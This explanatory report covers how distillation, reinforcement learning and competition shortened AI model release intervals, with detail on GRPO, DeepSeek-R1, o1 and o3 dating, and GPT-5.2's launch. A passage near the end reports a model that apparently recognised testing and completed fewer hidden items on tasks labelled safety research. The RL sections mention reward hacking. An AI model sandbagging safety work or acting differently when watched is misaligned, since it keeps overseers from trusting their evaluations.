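Distilled skill can also be narrow. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the mathematics competition, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it scored only 16.9%, compared with Sonnet's 38.9%.

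### On-policy distillation

A student model that learns only from its teacher's text isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher's answers rarely contain the errors a weaker model makes.

On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the answer. The teacher then reads the student's attempt and, at each position, computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities q towards the teacher's p, commonly by minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

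D = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

This is zero when the two agree, and it is largest when the student strongly favours a token that the teacher considers very unlikely.

RL also trains on the student's own attempts, but it typically gives one score for a whole answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this explains the difference in efficiency, since a single score provides the same amount of information however long the answer is, while a teacher provides more with every token. That somewhat overstates the teacher's advantage, because the student and teacher already agree about most tokens. But a wrong answer of several thousand tokens may have failed at one step, and only the teacher's scores show which step that was.

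Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares RL with on-policy distillation, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on text from teacher models. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, while distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%. On 64 GPUs, RL would take nearly twelve days and distillation about 28 hours.

Alibaba used distillation for most of the Qwen3 family. Its two flagships went through four stages of post-training. The six smaller models were instead trained from the flagships, first on text the flagships generated and then through on-policy distillation. The company said this took less development work and computing power. Distillation shortens a schedule most directly when a developer carefully tunes one or two large models and then produces the rest from them in days.

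The practice continued in 2025, when the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* described the same two phases of distillation for the smaller models in a family that also takes images. Alibaba then added RL, using a large model to filter the training problems. An early version of the flagship tried each image problem 16 times, and the researchers discarded any problem it never solved. By 2026 researchers were treating on-policy distillation as the standard method and looking for ways to do it without a stronger teacher.

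### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to have been trained from a larger, unreleased model. It was Anthropic's mid-sized model, yet it beat Claude 3 Opus, the company's largest, on almost all of Anthropic's own tests. Willison, in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, noted that it was also twice as fast as Opus and cost a fifth as much, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Engadget's *Anthropic’s newest Claude chatbot beats OpenAI’s GPT-4o in some benchmarks* reported that Anthropic promised a larger Claude 3.5 Opus for later in 2024, but the company did not release it that year.

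The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reported a rumour that Anthropic had built Opus 3.5, kept it private and used it to write training data for Sonnet.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in late January 2025, writing that no larger or costlier model had played any part in Sonnet's training. He put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. Read literally, his denial rules out both Claude 3 Opus and any secret successor as the teacher model.

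Amodei had a reason to want this to be true. His essay used Sonnet's modest cost to argue that DeepSeek's low costs were less remarkable than they seemed, and that figure would have been misleading if Sonnet had relied on an expensive, undisclosed teacher model. Still, he was in a position to know, and his wording left little room for an answer that was technically true but evasive. The rumour rests on circumstances that have other explanations.

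Amodei attributes cheaper models to steadily improving methods, which he guessed cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by about a factor of four each year. At that rate, costs would fall by a factor of 4^(108/365), or about 1.5, over 108 days, but the price fell by a factor of five. However, prices include profit margins, and Anthropic must have settled Opus's design well before its launch, so more than 108 days of improvements may separate the two models. Amodei also said that single improvements are occasionally worth a factor of ten. The gap leaves it unclear how Anthropic lowered the price so much, but it is only weak evidence against his denial.

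Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. By then, a finished Opus 3.5 could more plausibly have helped with training than in the spring. Amodei made no exception for the update, but he also said that Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months before he wrote, which fits only the June version, so it is unclear whether he meant to include the update.

That date helps to explain the 108-day interval. It puts the training between about late January and late April 2024, around the time Anthropic launched Claude 3, so Anthropic was probably preparing the next model before it had released the last one. Overlapping projects can produce a short interval without distillation.

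### Why distillation can't advance the frontier by itself

None of the six models that took the top spot on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024 is confirmed to be distilled, which is evidence against distillation having caused that year's rapid changes of leader. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is confirmed to be distilled, never led. The smaller models released that summer mostly lowered the price of existing abilities. In Alibaba's later tests, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 41.3 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, compared with 52.2 for the November version of GPT-4o.

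This is because a student model learns to imitate its teacher. In both the digit experiment and DeepSeek's, the student performed slightly worse than its teacher, so a chain of students, each taught by the last, would not surpass the original teacher. DeepSeek reached the same conclusion, writing that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

A developer might train a model too expensive to sell, distil it, and release a student that outperforms every model on the market. Distillation would then advance the public frontier, but the developer would already have made the advance internally when it trained the unreleased teacher. Distillation would affect when customers got the ability and how much they paid for it.

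The teacher can also be the same size as the student. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks of the same design and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single network of the same size, distilled from the average, reached 60.8%. A reasoning model could similarly learn from its own answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on an average attempt, but 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many attempts. A developer could train the model on those better answers. The improvement would come from the computing power spent on extra attempts, and distillation would make it permanent. It is limited by the model's ability to find good answers and recognise them.

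Two methods loosen the requirement further. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares a teacher with a reference model, such as the same teacher before RL, and trains the student to go further than the teacher did in the direction of the difference between them. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a pair of 4-billion-parameter models, one from before RL and one from after, to guide an 8-billion-parameter student. Each training step takes only 20% longer than a step of ordinary on-policy distillation from one small teacher. These experiments used models far smaller than any flagship. If the approach works at frontier scale, a developer would still have to do RL, but could do it on a small model and transfer the result to a large one, which would shorten the development of flagships too.

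Distillation's effect on release intervals therefore depends on which releases one counts. It quickly adds models to any list that includes small ones. For example, six of the eight Qwen3 models came from distillation. It should have little direct effect on how often flagships are released, but it could plausibly have an indirect one, because a smaller model needs fewer chips to serve each customer, which leaves more for training the next flagship. How much this mattered in 2024 is unknown.

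### Distillation between rivals

A company can also distil a competitor's model by buying access and saving its answers. This can be very cheap. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens to reason through a problem from a set of 2024 mathematics competitions. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price, 800,000 answers of that length would cost about $106,000, a tiny fraction of what Amodei said Sonnet cost to train. The actual cost could be higher, because the company would also pay for answers it rejected, or lower, because many useful answers would be shorter. Developers can make copying harder by hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, its first reasoning model.

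On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the US agencies dated the activity to "at least late 2024" and named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through several routes to get around access restrictions, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. The agencies also said the Chinese government probably knew.

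China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as calling distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. That is true of the technique, which Google used to train Gemini 1.5 Flash from a larger model of its own. The American complaint, however, is about unauthorised access and broken terms of use.

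*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes borrowing in the other direction, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. The makers of those models published them for others to use, so this is a poor parallel to what the agencies alleged.

The evidence that Chinese companies used distillation is stronger than the evidence of how much it helped them. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and finds increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor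 among several.

The evidence from DeepSeek fits the second view better. Amodei, who had reason to be suspicious of a competitor, took no position on the distillation reports and credited DeepSeek-V3 to real engineering innovations. DeepSeek also tested whether RL could teach reasoning to a model that had not been trained on a reasoning model's output. It used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first version of o1. After RL, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. This shows that RL works without copying, but not that R1's own training data was free of OpenAI's text.

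Scores on Epoch AI's index give a rough measure of how far Chinese models trail American ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.6 in December 2025, 229 days after OpenAI's o3 passed that level. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, 182 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. The gap seems to have narrowed, but each score is uncertain by several points, which is enough to account for the whole difference. No Chinese model had led the index by June 2026. Reliance on distillation could explain why Chinese companies stayed close behind without taking the lead, but so could having fewer chips.

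## From o1 to o3: reinforcement learning after pretraining

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. On 20 December it announced a much stronger one, o3. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, noted that day that the two announcements were only three months apart, and wrote that there was "every reason to believe this trajectory will continue". His colleague Jason Wei contrasted the three months with the one or two years between new pretrained models, and attributed the difference to reinforcement learning (RL) on chains of thought.

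If they were right, OpenAI had found a way to improve its best model several times a year without pretraining a new one each time, which distillation alone can't do. But three months is one of several possible measurements of the interval.

### Four ways to date the pair

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024 and o3 on 16 April 2025, so there are two candidate dates at each end.

| From | To | Days |
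|---|---|---|
| Release of o1-preview | Announcement of o3 | 99 |
| Release of o1-preview | Release of o3 | 216 |
| Release of full o1 | Announcement of o3 | 15 |
| Release of full o1 | Release of o3 | 132 |

The longest interval, 216 days, is about fourteen times the shortest, 15 days. The 15-day figure understates the gap because it counts from a late date for o1 to an early date for o3, before customers could use o3. The 216-day figure overstates it by using an early date for o1 and a late date for o3.

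The other two intervals each run between events of the same kind. When OpenAI (2024) launched o1-preview, it also published test results for the full o1, which it described as the next update and still in development. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the full model scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 44.6% for o1-preview and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The first published results for the full o1 and o3 are therefore 99 days apart, while the interval between their releases is 132 days.

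Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented o3 as the start of a new phase of AI (Goldman, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, 2024). According to VentureBeat, he expected a smaller model, o3-mini, by the end of January and o3 "shortly after that". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but o3 followed 75 days later. Of the 132 days between the releases of o1 and o3, 117 came after OpenAI had shown o3's results.

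The o3 that OpenAI released in April also differed from the version it had shown in December. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on visual puzzles, had evaluated the December version at OpenAI's invitation. That version scored 76% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with limited computing power and 88% with nearly unlimited power. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. At the high setting it answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score.

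OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version, so the 99-day interval ends with a prototype that customers never got. The released model accepted images as well as text, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power available per answer. OpenAI said that the December version's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released version was not trained directly on it. The released model's lower scores therefore don't show that it was worse in general.

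Another weakness of Wei's comparison is that the second model in any line should arrive faster than the first. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so o1 came at the end of a long research project, while o3 was the second product of a method that already worked.

Sources differ by twelve days on o1's release date because OpenAI released the model in two stages, during a series of launches spread over twelve weekdays in December. OpenAI gave ChatGPT customers the full o1 on the first day and opened it to software developers on the ninth, 17 December, which is the date Epoch AI uses. The interval between the developer launches of o1 and o3 is 120 days.

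### Learning from answers a program can check

OpenAI has described its training method only in outline. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the fullest public description of this kind of training, covering R1 and its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero directly from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first training it to imitate human examples. DeepSeek suspected that human-written reasoning would limit the approaches the model tried.

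Training needs a large stock of questions whose answers a program can check without anyone reading the model's reasoning. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

Each training step used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each, with some randomness so that they differed. DeepSeek instructed it to write its reasoning first and then its answer, using markers to separate the two. A program then rewarded answers separately for being correct and for using the right format.

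The next calculation compares each answer with the other attempts at the same question. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, …, r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12 and the model writes four attempts, ending in 12, 10, 144 and 7. All four use the right format, so the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The rewards for correctness are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the first attempt and lowers the probability of the other three.

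Later in training, the model may get three of the four right. Each correct attempt now has an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73. Rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones therefore produce the strongest adjustments. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, and the question has no effect.

DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and then made 16 updates, using 512 answers for each. By the last update, the model had already moved away from the version that wrote the answers. The formula that training maximises takes this into account:

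J = average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the training objective stops rising once a successful answer is 1 + ε times as likely as it was under the earlier version. For R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so the limit applied only once an answer had become eleven times as likely. DeepSeek found that a smaller ε removed too much of the training signal and a larger one could make training unstable.

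The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version of itself. If x is the reference model's probability for an answer divided by the current model's, then D = x − ln x − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave this term a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps.

The method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Proximal policy optimization, an older standard method, needs a second network to predict how well an unfinished answer will score. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the prediction is difficult when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and computing power the second network would need.

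R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps, or 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. The model increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches, since attempts that did this were more often correct. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and answer length and the score both jumped.

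The starting score of 15.6% matters because the method can only reinforce solutions that the model already sometimes finds on its own. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 93% when p is 15.6%, 15% when p is 1%, and under 2% when p is 0.1%. A weak base model would fail most hard problems on all 16 attempts and learn nothing from them. DeepSeek concluded that base models already contain much of the potential for complex reasoning. It noted that V3's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

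Automatic checking avoids the slow collection of human judgements that GPT-4 and Llama 3 needed. DeepSeek also chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning problems because, in long training runs, the model being trained tends to find answers that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to fix this would also have taken more computing power.

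### From a strong reasoner to a product

R1-Zero solved mathematics problems well but was unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek needed four more stages to turn the approach into R1, and published scores after each:

| Test | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | After RL on reasoning | After fine-tuning on a broader mix | R1, after a final round of RL |
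|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The extra work raised the model's mathematics score by two points and lowered its science score by four, but it made the model far better at following instructions and writing helpful replies. Much of this work depended on slower or less reliable signals. The final round of RL lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used a learned model of human preferences only in the last 400, because using it for longer led to reward hacking.

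The same kind of work probably explains part of the 117 days between o3's announcement and its release. OpenAI had a model with outstanding test results in December and released a different one, tuned for products, in April. RL with checkable answers shortens the time needed to train a strong reasoning model, but it does less to shorten the stages between training and launch.

### Why the next model could come sooner

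A developer that already has a good base model can start RL at once. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, made from the same base model, 25 days later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points. The frontier improved by only 3.8 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek surely began the RL before it released V3, so R1 took longer than 25 days to make, but it didn't have to wait for another pretraining run.

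The case of o1 is similar, as far as outsiders can tell. Epoch AI considers GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1 and attributes o1's large gains in science and mathematics to the new training method, which added little to total training compute. OpenAI did not disclose o3's base model when it launched, so some of the improvement from o1 to o3 may have come from better pretraining.

RL can also continue where an earlier run stopped. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming for the International Olympiad in Informatics. The new version was rated 1,807 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, up from o1's 1,673. A developer can repeat this whenever it has new problems to train on, and each time training stops, it has a working model that it could test or release.

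Small updates save testing time too. OpenAI (2024) had outside specialists test a nearly final version of o1, then improved how it followed instructions and formats without changing the base model. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied and repeated only some of its own safety evaluations on the released version. Reusing those results would have been much harder to justify if the base model had changed. Developers later made whole series of releases from one base model.

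Each reasoning model can also produce training data for the next. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that this was much of the purpose of a model like o1. Once it solves a hard problem, the developer can cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train a successor on the clean solution. Gwern was guessing about OpenAI, but DeepSeek did something similar between the stages of R1. It had a partly trained version answer each question several times and kept about 600,000 correct answers as examples for the next stage.

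The main reason may have been that the first reasoning models used so little computing power for RL. When OpenAI (2025) released o3, it wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Inference is the computation a model does when it answers a question. OpenAI said that performance still improved clearly, as it had when the company scaled up pretraining.

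A chart from the o3 launch plots AIME scores against training compute and puts o3 at ten times o1. Epoch AI concluded that the chart almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored around 25%, which would be implausible if the axis included pretraining.

DeepSeek's figures show why a tenfold increase was feasible. Training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. Epoch AI had estimated about 20%, based on roughly 2 trillion generated tokens. That token count looks too high, because R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would have totaled only 0.21 trillion tokens even if every one had reached the maximum length.

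Here is what happens if a developer in DeepSeek's position keeps multiplying its RL by ten:

| RL compute | RL GPU-hours (millions) | Days on V3's 2,048 chips | Total with base model (millions) | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as R1 | 0.15 | 3 | 2.9 | – |
| 10 times R1 | 1.5 | 30 | 4.3 | 1.5 times |
| 100 times R1 | 15 | 300 | 17 | 4 times |
| 1,000 times R1 | 147 | 3,000 | 150 | 9 times |

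The first tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by less than half and takes a month. The second takes most of a year on the same chips, longer than V3's pretraining took. After the third, RL accounts for nearly all of the total. Actual training times would also be longer than the table shows, because RL is harder to spread across many chips than pretraining, and a few very long answers can delay a whole round.

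Amodei made the same point in January 2025, in a passage quoted by Epoch AI. He wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were racing to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. He called this a crossover point, when a new method was still cheap enough for quick progress.

### Whether capabilities sped up

More frequent releases do not mean faster progress if each new model is only slightly better than the last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress became faster, using four measures of capability. Two are the ECI and the time horizon calculated by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch built the other two measures, one from several mathematics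 benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the historical data. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare them, Epoch fitted each curve to the early results, measured how far its predictions for the next six months were from models' actual scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a better test than checking which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

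Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well, so the study doesn't establish exactly how the acceleration happened.

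More frequent releases could have created a false appearance of acceleration by adding more points to the recent data. Epoch also ran the analysis with a value for every day, taken from straight lines drawn between successive records, so that ten small steps counted no more than one large one. The main conclusions stayed the same.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with no sign of acceleration. A single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each task and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent RL training hasn't focused on. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

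The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and RL works best. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. In OpenAI's blind comparisons of replies, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some tasks involving ordinary language. Even within programming, DeepSeek did little RL on large software engineering tasks because they take a long time to check, and R1 was not much better at them than V3.

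Epoch AI updated the ECI part of the analysis with data from September 2026. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. When OpenAI released o1-preview, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the one for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

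These rates suggest how RL could shorten release intervals. If a company released a new model after every 2-point gain on the ECI, it would release one every four months at 6 points a year, and one every 52 days at 14 points a year. Releases would become more frequent without the company lowering its standard for a worthwhile improvement.

It is harder to determine how much of the faster rate comes from RL. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, so the faster line also includes the effect of anything else that improved in 2025 and 2026, such as larger clusters and better pretraining data. Some supposedly non-reasoning models may also have learned from the output of reasoning models, as Epoch suspects of xAI's Grok 3.

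Epoch AI had earlier estimated that progress on the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October. The April date might be partly an artefact, because if the two fitted lines have to meet, the second must start rising before a sudden jump in the data in order to reach it. But it might also mean that some of the acceleration had nothing to do with RL.

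The clearest comparison comes from the few months when both kinds of model were coming out. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, scored 137.6. That is 5 points below o1, released almost three months earlier, and only 1 point above o1-mini, a small model from the previous September. This comparison deserves more weight than the difference between the two slopes because OpenAI released all three models within half a year.

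## How competition brought releases forward, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI published test results for o3 in advance, 117 days before customers could use a model of that name. A company with that much time between a working model and its launch can move the launch when a rival releases something better. Timing alone doesn't show that this happened, though journalists often explain releases this way. By 2025 some developer was launching a flagship about every two weeks, so almost any release came soon after a competitor's. Showing that a company moved a launch because of a rival requires an original date, a new date and a source who attributes the change to the rival. Among the best-known cases of 2025, only the launch of GPT-5.2 has all three.

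### OpenAI's reply to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Eight days later Sam Altman called it impressive for its price and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* quotes him as adding, "We will pull up some releases."

Altman said outright that a competitor would change OpenAI's schedule, but he didn't name the releases. BGR guessed that he meant o3. OpenAI released o3-mini three days after the post, but Altman had promised it for the end of January before R1 came out. The full o3 arrived later than he had suggested. If OpenAI did bring a release forward, it had never made the original date public.

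In the same post, however, Altman said OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising.

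On 5 December The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 up from later in the month to 9 December. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* attributes the information to people familiar with OpenAI's plans. The Verge's article, which techyes reproduced, gives pressure from competitors as the reason for the change. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

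OpenAI gave a different account. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Outside companies including Harvey, Notion and Shopify had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a nearly finished model before Altman sent his memo. OpenAI also told reporters that it was developing several releases at once (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*).

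Both accounts can be true, because a frontier model takes longer than ten days to build, but a company can quickly decide to launch one it already has. The Verge's sources were anonymous, but the launch date they gave in advance was off by only two days, which suggests that they knew the plans. Simo had an obvious reason to avoid describing the product as rushed. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a news article reposted by aggregoctt, adds that some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model further.

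If OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December, competition moved it forward by at most 20 days. The Verge's reporter also noted that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity and rivals' announcements, so the original date may never have been firm. In the same memo, OpenAI slowed work on other products, and it brought this release forward partly by taking staff and computing power from them.

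### Four launches in 25 days

Four leading developers released models within 25 days in late 2025. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

Chance would fairly often produce clusters that look like a chain reaction, with four developers all releasing flagship models within 24 days. If each developer released one every 75 days, independently of the others, the four would make about 19.5 releases a year. After any one release, the probability that a particular rival releases a flagship within the next 24 days is 24/75, and the probability that all three rivals do is (24/75)³, or 3.3%. Multiplying 19.5 by 3.3% gives 0.64 clusters a year, or roughly two every three years. If each developer released a flagship every 60 days, there would be about three clusters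 every two years.

Developers' release dates are not really independent, partly for reasons unrelated to competition. Most companies prefer not to launch in the last week of December, for example, which pushes releases into the weeks before. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3 Pro, far too soon to have built it in response. Anthropic could have chosen the release date in response, but there is no known earlier plan to compare that date with, as there is for GPT-5.2.

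### What happened to testing

A company can also launch sooner by shortening its tests before release. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work and iteration before it released GPT-4. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date set by its leaders, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

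OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google presented Gemini 1.5 Flash at its annual developer conference. Google announces the conference date months ahead, so OpenAI could easily have timed its launch to come first. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is how close the dates are.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

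Automation could account for some of the reduction. A program can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a company can reuse the questions for every model. Automation helps less with slower testing, in which a chemist or a security specialist tries one approach after another and learns from the failures. If the GPT-4 tester was right, the testers would have missed some of what they found if they had had only a week.

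Customers had been waiting for o3 since December, yet some testers had less than a week with it, so a short testing period doesn't necessarily mean that a model reached customers quickly.

Google took a different shortcut with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model on 25 March 2025 but published the model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it had already done the safety testing. The delay meant that outsiders could not examine the results while people were starting to use the model, though it is poor evidence that Google shortened its tests. Three weeks was a long delay at this pace of releases, since the model held the top spot on the ECI for only 22 days.

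When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it said that customers had tested the model for several weeks, but they were checking how well it worked in their products. Simo said that the model improved on nearly every safety measure, including self-harm and emotional reliance, and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its protocols. Neither statement gives the length of the safety tests.

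In November 2026 OpenAI brought in two independent evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, a Chinese commentary on the pace of releases, describes results that make short tests harder to trust. Apollo found signs that the model knew it was being tested in 41% of samples at high reasoning effort. METR gave it tasks with hidden scoring items, and it completed nearly 40% fewer of those items when the task was labelled safety research than when it was labelled capability research. Testers of such a model have to check whether it behaves in use as it does in the test, which takes time that testers of GPT-4 could use to look for dangerous abilities.

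### Customers who don't commit

AI companies feel pressure to respond promptly to a rival's release because their customers can leave quickly. A business that uses a model through a standard software interface can often switch to another company's model with modest changes to its code.

In early December 2025, businesses split their spending 60 to 40 between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). By mid-March, the balance had reversed. Several executives at Fortune 500 companies told Axios that they didn't want to settle on one model while the technology was changing so fast. In April, company IT teams were likewise avoiding long commitments so that they could switch providers, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). By then OpenAI was regaining ground, as its programming product Codex rapidly closed the gap with Anthropic's Claude Code.

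When customers can switch easily, a company starts losing them as soon as it falls behind a rival, but they can return when it releases a better model. If customers signed five-year contracts instead, a company would risk losing much more by launching a month after its competitor, because anyone who chose the competitor that month would be committed for five years. Easy switching therefore gives companies more reason to improve their models often than to rush any single release.

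Frequent releases also burden buyers. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, describes managers spending a lot of time and money comparing the prices and abilities of new models. Zhen Lu, chief executive of the AI startup Runpod, called "model fatigue" a real problem and thought companies felt they had to keep making noise. Tauschek and Wong (2026), in *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*, advise buyers to expect models to change every few weeks and to judge vendors partly on how easy they are to leave. If buyers follow this advice, switching will become even easier.

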